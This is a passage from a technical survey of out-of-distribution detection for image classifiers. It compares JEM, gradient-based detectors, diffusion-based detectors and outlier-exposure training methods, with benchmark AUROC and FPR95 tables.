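The last two terms of $L$ are a surrogate loss. Their value is not the negative log-density, but their gradient estimates the right one. (The published pseudocode has these two terms the other way round, and minimising that version would lower the score of real images.)

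The sampling is approximate. In exact Langevin dynamics, a step of this size would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.41, which would obscure an image whose values lie between −1 and 1. JEM adds noise of 0.01, so its samples mostly move towards higher scores. Grathwohl and colleagues split the objective partly to keep this bias out of the classification loss. When they instead trained a separate density for each class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.1%, compared with 92.9% for JEM.

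A Wide ResNet, the same type of network that JEM uses, reached 95.8% accuracy with ordinary training. Most of the gap between the two comes from removing batch normalisation, which alone lowered accuracy to 93.6%. JEM's larger drawback is the computation it needs. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so each JEM update takes roughly 21 times as much. Its training also regularly diverged.

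### JEM's results, and its confidence on noise

Grathwohl and colleagues compared several scores, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. The table gives the scores' AUROCs. Approximate mass is minus the length of the energy score's gradient with respect to the input.

| | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Uniform noise | Blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
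| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| JEM, approximate mass | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Plain classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

JEM's density is a large improvement on Glow's and, unlike Glow's, does not rank house numbers above photographs. But it is worse at detecting SVHN and CIFAR-100 than the confidence of either classifier. Approximate mass narrows this gap but does not close it. The clearest gain from joint training is on CelebA, where JEM's confidence scores 0.79 and the plain classifier's scores 0.62.

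The uniform noise result is a serious problem for the idea that joint training cures overconfidence. JEM's density separates the noise from photographs perfectly, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.41, so a randomly chosen noise image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen photograph more often than not. The plain classifier, which had no generative training, scores 0.97. AUROC only measures how the confidences rank, but JEM was about 93% accurate on CIFAR-10 and well calibrated there, so its confidence on photographs was generally high, and its confidence on noise must often have been high too.

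Both results can occur in one network because shifting all the logits equally changes the energy score but not the class probabilities. Training can therefore lower the likelihood the network assigns to noise without lowering its confidence when it classifies that noise.

Grathwohl and colleagues showed that joint training reduces another kind of overconfidence. On CIFAR-100 test images, the plain network's confidence far exceeded its accuracy, while JEM was almost perfectly calibrated, though two percentage points less accurate. They also altered noise until each network classified it as a car with more than 90% confidence. The plain network reached that confidence on images that still looked like noise, whereas JEM's images had visible parts of cars. This result is encouraging, but it concerns a few images made by one search, and the AUROC of 0.41 comes from unaltered noise.

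### Reading the gradients of every layer

Dauncey and colleagues kept the generative model but used its parameter gradients instead of its density to detect outliers. After training, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the weights should be small on familiar images, because the weights already fit them. An outlier should have a larger gradient, just as a stray point can pull a fitted regression line towards it.

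This also removes the dependence on encoding. Converting an image to another colour system adds a term to its log-density that depends on the image but not on the weights, so the term's gradient with respect to the weights is zero.

The total length of the gradient is a poor score because gradient sizes differ between layers by orders of magnitude, so a few layers dominate the total. A standard correction uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, the average of $uu^{\top}$ over the model's own samples, where $u$ is the gradient for one input. The corrected squared length is $u^{\top}F^{-1}u$, which gives more weight to parameters whose gradients are usually small. For the Glow model tested, which has about 44 million parameters, storing $F$ would take about 7,700 terabytes.

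They therefore treated each layer separately and replaced its part of $F$ with a multiple of the identity matrix. What remains for layer $j$ is the squared length of its gradient, $f_j(x)$. On held-out familiar images they measured the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of $\log f_j$. The outlier score is then, up to a constant,

$$\sum_j\frac{(\log f_j(x)-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}.$$

An unusually small gradient in a layer raises this score as much as an unusually large one, so the method tests whether gradients are typical rather than whether they are small.

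The approximation is rough because it ignores the off-diagonal entries of $F$. In the layers that Dauncey and colleagues examined, diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others. But in a layer with 1,000 weights, each row has 999 off-diagonal entries, which together would be about 200 times as large as the diagonal entry. The sum also treats layers as independent, although neighbouring layers are strongly correlated. The case for the method therefore depends on its test results.

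The gradient method performs well with Glow. Across twenty pairs of image sets, its AUROC on single images averages 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the typicality test. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, it scored 0.875 on SVHN and 0.516 on CelebA, while typicality scored 0.860 and 0.368. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.73 for the gradient method and 0.70 for typicality. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, the gradient method scored only 0.557, compared with 0.901 for typicality. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers, 1,353 compared with the diffusion model's 276. They also used only one step of the diffusion model's likelihood, because the full calculation takes about a minute per image.

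### Diffusion detectors in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent generative detectors use diffusion models but avoid their likelihoods. A common approach adds noise to a test image, uses the model to remove it, and treats a large difference from the original as a sign of an outlier. This can fail when the noise is heavy. Suppose familiar data lie at 1 and −1 and an outlier lies at 0. A very noisy value could have come from either 1 or −1, so the model's best estimate is always close to 0. Its squared error is about 1 for the familiar data and almost 0 for the outlier.

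In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove a general version of this for two parallel sheets of data with outliers midway between them. With less noise, the outliers are again reconstructed worse than the data. Their detector also measures how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes to the noisy image in 32 random directions. In the example, the best guess changes fastest around 0, where it switches from −1 to 1, so the response there is large even when the reconstruction is good. *EigenScore* (2025) uses a related quantity, the model's remaining uncertainty about the original image.

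Javid and colleagues compared these methods on all twelve pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. None of the methods uses class labels. The table gives AUROCs, and CIFAR-10 is the familiar set in the first two columns.

| | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Average of 12 pairs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.584 | – |
| Typicality | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.701 | – |
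| Reconstruction error | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.817 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.897 | 0.28 |

On CIFAR-10, DUO now slightly exceeds the AUROCs that Grathwohl and colleagues reported for a plain classifier's confidence, and it needs no labels. It is less reliable in other tests. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, its AUROC on CelebA was 0.544, barely better than chance.

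Another approach models the density of a trained network's features instead of pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier and computed likelihoods in that feature space. The AUROC was 0.933 on SVHN and 0.865 on CIFAR-100, so the method avoided Glow's reversal on SVHN. But on a 200-class version of ImageNet, it scored 0.522 on near outliers, compared with 0.709 for a single normal distribution fitted to the features and 0.837 for softmax confidence with temperature scaling. Järve and colleagues suspect that their density model was too small for 200 classes.

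The strongest recent results come from a method that uses no diffusion model. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, and measures their Mahalanobis distance (distance scaled by the data's spread) from the familiar data. The method averaged 0.990 AUROC over nine pairs with one pass through the network, while DUO's results on the same pairs average 0.969. However, DINOv3 may have been trained on pictures much like the outliers, which could explain part of the method's success.

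Small differences in scores between papers mean little, because papers can report very different scores for the same method on the same datasets. LMD, for example, is a detector that erases parts of an image and has a diffusion model fill them in. Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.821 for it on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while the DINOv3 comparison lists 0.992.

### Beyond the range of the pixels

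All of these test images, including the noise and the blanks, have pixel values within the normal range. Each has 3,072 values between −1 and 1, so no two can be more than about 111 units apart. Elflein's result with unscaled handwritten characters shows how completely a ranking can reverse when pixel values fall outside that range.

A flow has some protection there, because its density integrates to 1. If a detector accepts the inputs with a density above $c$, the accepted region can have a volume of at most $1/c$. But this doesn't limit how far the region extends. It could include thin spikes that extend outward forever, and a benchmark image has almost no chance of falling in one.

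JEM lacks even this protection, since nothing in its training guarantees a finite $Z$ over unbounded inputs. Its loss lowers the energy score only at the points its sampling chains reach. The chains start within the pixel range and last about 400 steps on average, given a 5% chance of a restart at each update. JEM's perfect AUROC on uniform noise therefore doesn't show how it would do on the same noise multiplied by 100. Its classifier is still a ReLU network, so the overconfidence theorem applies to it no matter how well its density separates photographs.

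Distances between features raise a different difficulty, because they can be bounded no matter how far away the input is. If the features of DINOv3, a transformer, come straight from a layer normalisation, their length has a fixed limit, and so does the Mahalanobis distance. Whether a distant input crosses the detector's threshold then depends on where its features fall within that limit, which an AUROC on photographs doesn't measure.

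## Benchmark tests of gradient detectors

Dauncey and colleagues' gradient method needs a trained generative model. Most gradient detectors instead use an ordinary classifier and differentiate one of its outputs with respect to the image's pixels, the network's weights or a point in its feature space. Some work on an already trained network at test time, while others change how the network is trained.

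### A small step towards higher confidence

ODIN, one of the earliest, uses the input gradient. It divides the logits by a large temperature $T$, often 1,000, and works out which way each pixel would have to change to raise the probability of the predicted class. It then moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction and takes the confidence on the altered image as its score. For a small step,

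$$S(\tilde x)\approx S(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x S(x)\rVert_1 ,$$

so an image scores highly if the classifier is confident about it or if its confidence rises steeply. The step helps only if confidence rises more steeply on familiar images than on outliers.

The temperature has an effect of its own. At $T=1000$ all the probabilities are close to $1/K$, and confidence is about

$$\frac1K+\frac{f_{\max}-\bar f}{KT},$$

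where $\bar f$ is the average logit. Even without the step, ODIN would therefore rank images differently from ordinary confidence, by how far the largest logit stands above the average.

It is hard to tell how much the gradient contributes. When Huang and colleagues ran ODIN on ImageNet as a baseline for GradNorm, they found that the gradient step gave no further improvement, so they set $\varepsilon$ to 0 and used no gradient. ODIN's average FPR95 was 73.0%, against 77.0% for confidence. On CIFAR-10, with a step of 0.004, ODIN's average was 39.1%, against 60.5% for confidence. But in *GROOD*, ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023) report that ODIN does worse than confidence on CIFAR-10 with a different network, with an AUROC of 0.880 against 0.907 on far outliers and 0.829 against 0.880 on near ones.

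### Penalties on the input gradient during training

Jevnisek and Avidan (2022), in *Learning ODIN*, tried to train a classifier so that ODIN's step would work better on it. They add a "gradient quotient" to the usual loss:

$$Q=\frac{\lVert\nabla_x\,\hat p(y\mid x)\rVert_1}{\sum_{j\neq y}\lVert\nabla_x\,\hat p(j\mid x)\rVert_1}.$$

The aim is a large gradient for the correct class $y$ on familiar images. But training minimises the loss, and minimising $Q$ shrinks its numerator, so the formula as printed works against this aim. Its effect is also very small. The class probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero, and $Q$ can never exceed 1. Jevnisek and Avidan multiply $Q$ by $10^{-6}$, so it adds at most $10^{-6}$ to the loss, while the ordinary loss on an image classified correctly with 99% confidence is about 0.01.

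Their results are mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and ten outlier sets, the average AUROC rose from 0.891 to 0.936 for a ResNet-18 and stayed at 0.89 for a ResNet-34. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the ResNet-34 dropped from 0.845 to 0.820. Raising the weight on $Q$ by a factor of 100,000 changed AUROC by less than half a point. These changes are all consistent with ordinary variation between training runs. The gains were clearer when they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on the quotient alone for one epoch, with 30 ImageNet classes as the familiar set. On CIFAR-100 outliers, AUROC rose from 0.922 to 0.996, but accuracy on the 30 classes also rose, from 69.6% to 80.9%, so part of the gain may come from extra training on the familiar images.

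Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduce GReg, which adds a penalty on the input gradient of the energy score to Liu and colleagues' training with auxiliary outliers. Liu and colleagues' training raises the score on familiar images and lowers it on the outliers, but doesn't control the score close to those images. GReg penalises the length of the gradient at images the network already scores correctly. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and an image's score is $m$ from the threshold, no alteration smaller than $m/L$ can change the decision. Sharifi and colleagues don't calculate $L$, so this argument motivates the penalty but doesn't certify the detector's decisions.

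On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 11.1% to 7.9% for a ResNet-18, with similar gains for two other networks. On a task with ten ImageNet classes, it raised FPR95 from 45.2% to 47.3%, although AUROC improved from 0.886 to 0.901.

A second version, GReg+, also selects the auxiliary outliers by clustering them and sampling by energy score. Its gains were much larger, but came mostly from this selection. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 64.4% with Liu and colleagues' training, 31.8% with the new selection and no gradient penalty, and 30.6% with both.

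### Should an outlier's gradient be large or small?

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expect outliers to have large parameter gradients, while Huang and colleagues expect small ones. Both papers report success despite these opposite expectations, mainly because they take gradients of different losses.

Lee and AlRegib give every test image a label that marks all the classes as correct at once. Their loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so its derivative with respect to logit $f_k$ is proportional to $\sigma(f_k)-1$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. GradNorm's derivative is $\hat p_k-1/K$, so the two losses differ, although Igoe and colleagues treat them as the same. For example, an outlier could have features of the same size as those of the photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, but three logits of 0. The squared gradient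 of the last layer would then be 2.3 times as large for the outlier as for the photograph under Lee and AlRegib's loss, while the outlier's gradient would be exactly zero under GradNorm's.

Lee and AlRegib's detector also doesn't depend on whether outliers have larger or smaller gradients than familiar images. They measure the squared gradient length separately for each set of weights and biases, and train a small network on these measurements to tell familiar images from outliers, so the network can learn a difference in either direction.

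The training data for that small network are a serious weakness. For each pair of image sets, Lee and AlRegib train it on 40% of the images, including 40% of the outliers, and test it on another 20%, so the training and test outliers come from the same collection. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.998, compared with 0.883 for confidence, which used no outliers for training. Huang and colleagues repeated the method on ImageNet with uniform noise as the training outliers. The average AUROC was 0.783, slightly below the 0.793 for confidence, though on Textures, a set of surface patterns, the method still scored higher than GradNorm (0.842 against 0.811).

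### GradNorm's results

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet. The outliers were 10,000 images each from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN (scenes) and Places (scenes), along with all 5,640 images in Textures. They chose iNaturalist, SUN and Places classes that do not overlap with ImageNet's, though an image from such a class can still contain an ImageNet object. None of the detectors in the table uses a classifier trained on outliers.

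| | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 77.0% | 0.793 |
| ODIN | 73.0% | 0.826 |
| Energy score | 71.0% | 0.827 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.7% | 0.620 |
| GradNorm | 54.7% | 0.863 |

In the main result, GradNorm's FPR95 was 16.33 points lower than the energy score's. With a DenseNet-121 it was 10.3 points lower, but AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.881 compared with 0.873.

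Performance depends heavily on which gradients are used and how their length is measured. Using the gradients for all the network's weights instead of only the last layer's raised FPR95 to 69.4%. Measuring length as the square root of the summed squares, rather than as the sum of absolute values, raised it to 76.8%. Detection was also worse with larger networks, with FPR95 rising in a family of five from 55.8% for one of the smaller networks to 66.2% for the largest.

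GradNorm's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.931 with a ResNet-20. With a ResNet-18, ElAraby and colleagues report 0.549 on near outliers and 0.576 on far ones, little better than chance. Both tests used SVHN, Textures and Places365 as outlier sets, so the choice of outliers can't easily explain the gap. The ResNet-18 is much bigger than the ResNet-20, and its lower scores fit the trend on ImageNet, but the two networks were also trained differently.

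On transformers, the relationship between gradient size and familiarity reversed. With ImageNet as the familiar set, ElAraby and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.393 on near outliers and 0.418 on far ones for a ViT-B-16, and 0.476 and 0.355 for a Swin-T. These values are below 0.5, so outliers tended to have *larger* gradients than familiar images. Lee and AlRegib would have expected this, although the gradients were computed with GradNorm's loss.

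Layer normalisation may contribute to this in the ViT. It largely fixes the length of the feature vector, so the sum of absolute feature values mainly reflects how evenly the features are spread. There is no obvious reason why familiar images should have more evenly spread features.

### Detection without the gradient

GradNorm's last-layer score is a feature factor times an output factor, so Igoe and colleagues asked whether the product is any better than the output factor alone. They took ready-made classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and tested each one with the other two datasets as outliers, which gave six pairs, using 10,000 test images from each dataset. They compared seven gradient scores, most in both last-layer and all-layer versions, with scores that need no gradient. The table gives AUROCs for the main scores, with last-layer gradients.

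| Familiar set, outliers | Confidence | GradNorm's output factor | GradNorm | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.896 | 0.963 |
| MNIST, SVHN | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10, MNIST | 0.924 | 0.928 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.995 | 0.919 |
| SVHN, MNIST | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.735 | 0.840 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.931 |
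| Average | 0.932 | 0.935 | 0.906 | 0.925 |

The all-layer version of ExGrad had the highest average of any gradient score, at 0.926. ExGrad's output factor alone averaged 0.933 and plain confidence averaged 0.932, both higher than every gradient score.

These differences are small compared with the variation between pairs, which has a standard deviation of about 0.06 for the output factors and 0.09 for GradNorm. The pair-by-pair results are more convincing than the averages. GradNorm's output factor beats GradNorm on every pair except CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the feature factor helps a lot. But the six pairs involve only three classifiers, all for simple ten-class problems.

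On ImageNet, the output factor no longer performs best. Igoe and colleagues used the same kind of network and outlier sets as Huang and colleagues, and found an average AUROC of 0.816 for the output factor and 0.864 for GradNorm. ExGrad did badly, at 0.694. Multiplying GradNorm's feature factor by the energy score gave the best result in this comparison, 0.879, and beat GradNorm on all four outlier sets. This method also needs no gradient. A different measure of feature size raised the result to 0.917, but Igoe and colleagues chose that measure using the test images and acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

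The case against last-layer gradients is strong because both algebra and benchmarks support it. A last-layer gradient is a function of the features and the probabilities, so it contains no information beyond them. At most, it combines them in a useful way, and other combinations work as well or better.

To test Lee and AlRegib's explanation that outliers require new features, Igoe and colleagues designed a score whose loss also includes one training image from each class. Fitting this loss requires the network to classify real images, so the gradients of earlier layers should help if the explanation is right. Instead, the version using all layers averaged 0.787, while the version using only the last layer averaged 0.925. This result counts against using the total length of the gradient, but the earlier layers may still be informative. A few layers with large gradients can dominate the total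 length, as Dauncey and colleagues found in generative models, and the length also leaves out the gradient's direction.

### Detectors that use the gradient's direction

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the gradient's direction. They differentiate the energy score with respect to all the weights and rescale each component by its typical size on the training data. Because this gradient has as many components as the network has weights, they project it onto a small subspace, spanned either by the main directions in which training gradients vary or by the average gradient of each class. For a ten-class problem, the part of a test gradient that the projection left out was about 8% as long as the original gradient with 200 main directions, and 68% as long with the ten class averages.

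Wu and colleagues then feed the reduced gradients to existing detectors in place of the usual features, which is close to the comparison missing from Igoe and colleagues' study. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the best ordinary detector was ReAct, which clips unusually large features. Its FPR95 fell from 30.7% to 23.0% when it used reduced gradients, and an ensemble of gradients and ordinary features reached 19.6%. Confidence and the energy score each improved by about 30 points after Wu and colleagues trained an extra linear layer on the gradients. Mahalanobis distance on the gradients did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.493. Still, this is the best evidence here that whole gradients contain useful information that final-layer features lack.

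GROOD, the detector of ElAraby and colleagues, differentiates with respect to a point in feature space. It represents each class by the average of its training features, called a prototype, and adds one artificial prototype for outliers. To make that one, it blends the early-layer features of each training image with the prototype of the second most likely class, passes the blends through the rest of the network and averages the results. The detector then does the following for a test image with features $h$:

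1. Measure the distance from $h$ to every prototype and turn the negative distances into probabilities with a softmax. Let $p_o$ be the probability of the outlier prototype, which lies at $c_o$.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss with respect to $c_o$, which is
$$p_o\,\frac{h-c_o}{\lVert h-c_o\rVert_2}.$$
3. Take the distance from this vector to the nearest such vector from a training image. A large distance marks an outlier.

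The formula again makes differentiation unnecessary. GROOD is a nearest-neighbour detector on transformed features, and its success doesn't contradict the findings of Igoe and colleagues.

ElAraby and colleagues compared it with other detectors on OpenOOD v1.5. The table gives AUROCs for near and far outliers. GAIA detects abnormal gradients with respect to a network's features, and ASH prunes and rescales the features before computing an energy score.

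| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| GradNorm | 0.549 / 0.576 | 0.701 / 0.691 | 0.728 / 0.843 | 0.730 / 0.903 |
| GAIA | 0.851 / 0.921 | 0.708 / 0.862 | 0.751 / 0.881 | 0.670 / 0.902 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.782 / 0.806 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.951 |
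| GROOD | 0.912 / 0.938 | 0.789 / 0.844 | 0.834 / 0.922 | 0.789 / 0.948 |

GROOD is at or near the top in most columns, and it is more consistent than ASH, which does well on ImageNet and poorly on CIFAR-10. But its lead is often tiny, and on near outliers for CIFAR-100 it does worse than confidence. ElAraby and colleagues say GROOD has the best result on far outliers for CIFAR-100, but their table shows GAIA ahead, though GAIA's results varied widely between runs. When GROOD used only the gradient's length, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.894 and 0.924, so the direction and the nearest-neighbour step together add between one and two points.

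Gu, Qiao and Li, in *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), use the gradient to find the 5% of features to which the predicted class's logit is most sensitive. They set these features to zero and compute the energy score from the new logits. The idea is that an outlier's high logit often depends on a few accidental activations, while a familiar image's logit depends on a broader set of features.

By default, the method edits the features in the penultimate layer. If a linear layer computes the logits from these features, the gradient of a logit is that class's row of weights, which is the same for every image with the same predicted class. The method would then remove a fixed set of features for each class and would not need to compute gradients at test time.

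On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 7.9%, against 13.9% for ConjNorm, the next best method. On CIFAR-100, the averages are 23.2% and 28.3%. The exact figures may not be reliable. In the ImageNet experiments, six baseline detectors have the same results on a MobileNetV2 as on a ResNet-50, to two decimal places. Even the standard deviations over five runs match, which would not happen with two different networks. A separate test of the default settings on CIFAR-100 gives 25.8% instead of 23.2%. Gu and colleagues also leave GradNorm out of their comparisons.

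### Broad comparisons from 2026

Two large studies test GradNorm alongside many other detectors, but neither settles how the newer gradient methods rank. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compares detectors on convolutional networks trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. It uses four sets of familiar images, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and groups the outlier sets by their distance from the familiar images in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Its measures also count mistakes on familiar images, so the results aren't directly comparable with AUROCs.

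On the convolutional networks, detectors based on the geometry of the features did best under strong shifts. On the transformer, GradNorm was among the consistently competitive methods, whereas ElAraby and colleagues found that its AUROCs on transformers were below chance. The two studies used different familiar sets, training and measures. Their disagreement is a good reason to check GradNorm's sign on known outliers before relying on it with a new network.

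In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, using eight outlier sets. GradNorm is the only detector they class as gradient-based (they group ODIN with methods that use the classifier's output). Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly as newer training recipes raised accuracy further. No detector was best for every kind of training. Most of the results in this section come from one or a few networks per familiar set, so a lead of one or two points may disappear with a different training recipe.

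### None of these experiments uses distant inputs

The outliers in all these tests are photographs, digits, textures or noise. Even the "extreme" outliers used by Krumpl and colleagues are MNIST digits and pictures of clothing, which look very different from ImageNet images but still have ordinary pixel values. Hein and colleagues scaled inputs beyond the pixel range, but none of the experiments above does so. The definitions of the scores still allow some predictions for a ReLU network.

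ODIN fails to detect the same outliers that confidence misses, because its small step changes the logits by only a limited amount and can't offset the growing gap between them. Gradient Short-Circuit computes an energy score from a subset of the features, and this score also grows without limit if any of the logits computed from that subset keeps rising. GReg flattens the energy score around its training images but doesn't constrain the slopes in regions far from them.

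GROOD's score levels off far out in feature space. The distances to any two prototypes there differ by an amount that depends only on direction, so $p_o$ and the gradient approach constants. In the small example, with class prototypes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and outlier prototype $(0.5,0.5)$, the score is 0 at the training data and 0.49 at $x=0$, midway between the classes. It is 0.21 at $x=10$ and at most 0.23 beyond that. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore reject the midpoint but accept every distant input.

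Mahalanobis distance on Wu and colleagues' reduced gradients should work better. The gradient of the energy score with respect to a last-layer weight is a feature times a class probability, so it grows with the features. The distance from the training gradients grows too, unless the projection removes that component. But this variant scored 0.493 on ImageNet, so it would probably reject inputs at extreme distances while failing to separate ordinary photographs.

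## Experiments with training on outliers

Most gradient detectors take a classifier trained without outliers and look in its output for signs that an input is unfamiliar. A more direct method is to train the classifier on outliers too, penalising confident predictions on them. This often improves benchmark results a great deal, but the improvement depends on the choice of training outliers.

### Outlier exposure

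Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add one term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{familiar }(x,y)}\big[-\log\hat p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{outlier }x'}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat p(k\mid x')\Big].$$

The term after $\lambda$ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output. It is smallest when the classifier assigns every class probability $1/K$. For images, Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

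Suppose the photograph with probabilities 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for truck is an outlier. Its outlier loss is 1.84, and the minimum for three classes is 1.10. The derivative with respect to each logit is $\hat p_k-1/K$, which gives 0.511, −0.219 and −0.291, so a training step lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. The outlier loss is the same, apart from a constant, as the loss that GradNorm differentiates at test time.

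Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks with this loss for ten epochs. For CIFAR and SVHN classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. The test outliers came from other collections. The table gives average AUROCs with confidence as the score.

| Familiar set | Before | After outlier exposure |
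|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.827 | 0.977 |

Training on outliers also helps density models. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned PixelCNN++ to give outliers a lower log-density than CIFAR-10 photographs by a fixed margin. Before fine-tuning, the model showed the familiar failure of usually giving SVHN images a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.158. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 0.758.

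### Why detection carries over to new outliers

No training collection can contain every kind of outlier, so the method is useful only if what the network learns also applies to kinds it hasn't seen. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it learns cues for whether an input belongs to the familiar set, and that these cues also work on other outliers. Their digit classifier supports this, because training it with pictures of natural scenes as outliers made it better at rejecting emojis and other icons, with an AUROC of 0.998 instead of 0.964.

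A network trained on poorly chosen outliers can learn to recognise them by a cue that is too narrow to detect other outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of the training images as outliers, the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary, helped only slightly. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.881 without outliers, 0.896 with the GAN images and 0.972 after further fine-tuning on real outlier images.

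The variety of outliers matters more than their number. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added almost nothing. Using only 50,000 of the web pictures also made little difference. Outliers that resemble the familiar data can help, but when Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers extra weight, the classifier became slightly worse at detecting noise.

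Using the web pictures as training outliers may inflate the CIFAR results. The web pictures and both CIFAR sets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a CIFAR-10 classifier's training outliers share a source with its CIFAR-100 test outliers.

### CEDA and ACET: noise instead of photographs

At about the same time, Hein and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a collection at all. Their method, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), trains on the blurred noise images from their tests, which make up half of each batch. Its loss is

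$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\hat p(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{Z}\Big[\max_k\log\hat p(k\mid Z)\Big],$$

where $Z$ is a random noise image and $\lambda=1$. The noise term is the log of the confidence, which is also lowest at the uniform distribution.

The outlier terms in CEDA and outlier exposure differ most when the classifier is very confident. The derivative of CEDA's term with respect to the largest logit is one minus the confidence, so at a confidence of 0.9999 it is only 0.0001. The same derivative for outlier exposure with ten classes is about 0.9. CEDA could therefore be slow to correct its worst errors, though in practice it reduced confidence on noise to the minimum.

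ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) replaces each noise image with the most confidently classified image it can find nearby:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\hat p(y_i\mid x_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{Z}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty\le 0.3}\ \max_k\log\hat p(k\mid u)\Big].$$

The search for $u$ takes 40 gradient steps of 0.0075 per pixel, just enough to reach the limit of 0.3. If each search step counts as one ordinary training pass, ACET needs roughly 21 times as much computation as CEDA.

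Hein and colleagues trained all three networks in the table on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives mean confidence, followed by AUROC for the outlier sets.

| | Plain | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 / 0.850 | 0.327 / 0.978 | 0.263 / 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 / 0.856 | 0.761 / 0.850 | 0.764 / 0.852 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 / 0.872 | 0.735 / 0.864 | 0.745 / 0.858 |
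| Noise | 0.825 / 0.827 | 0.100 / 1.000 | 0.100 / 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 / 0.035 | 0.985 / 0.032 | 0.112 / 0.999 |

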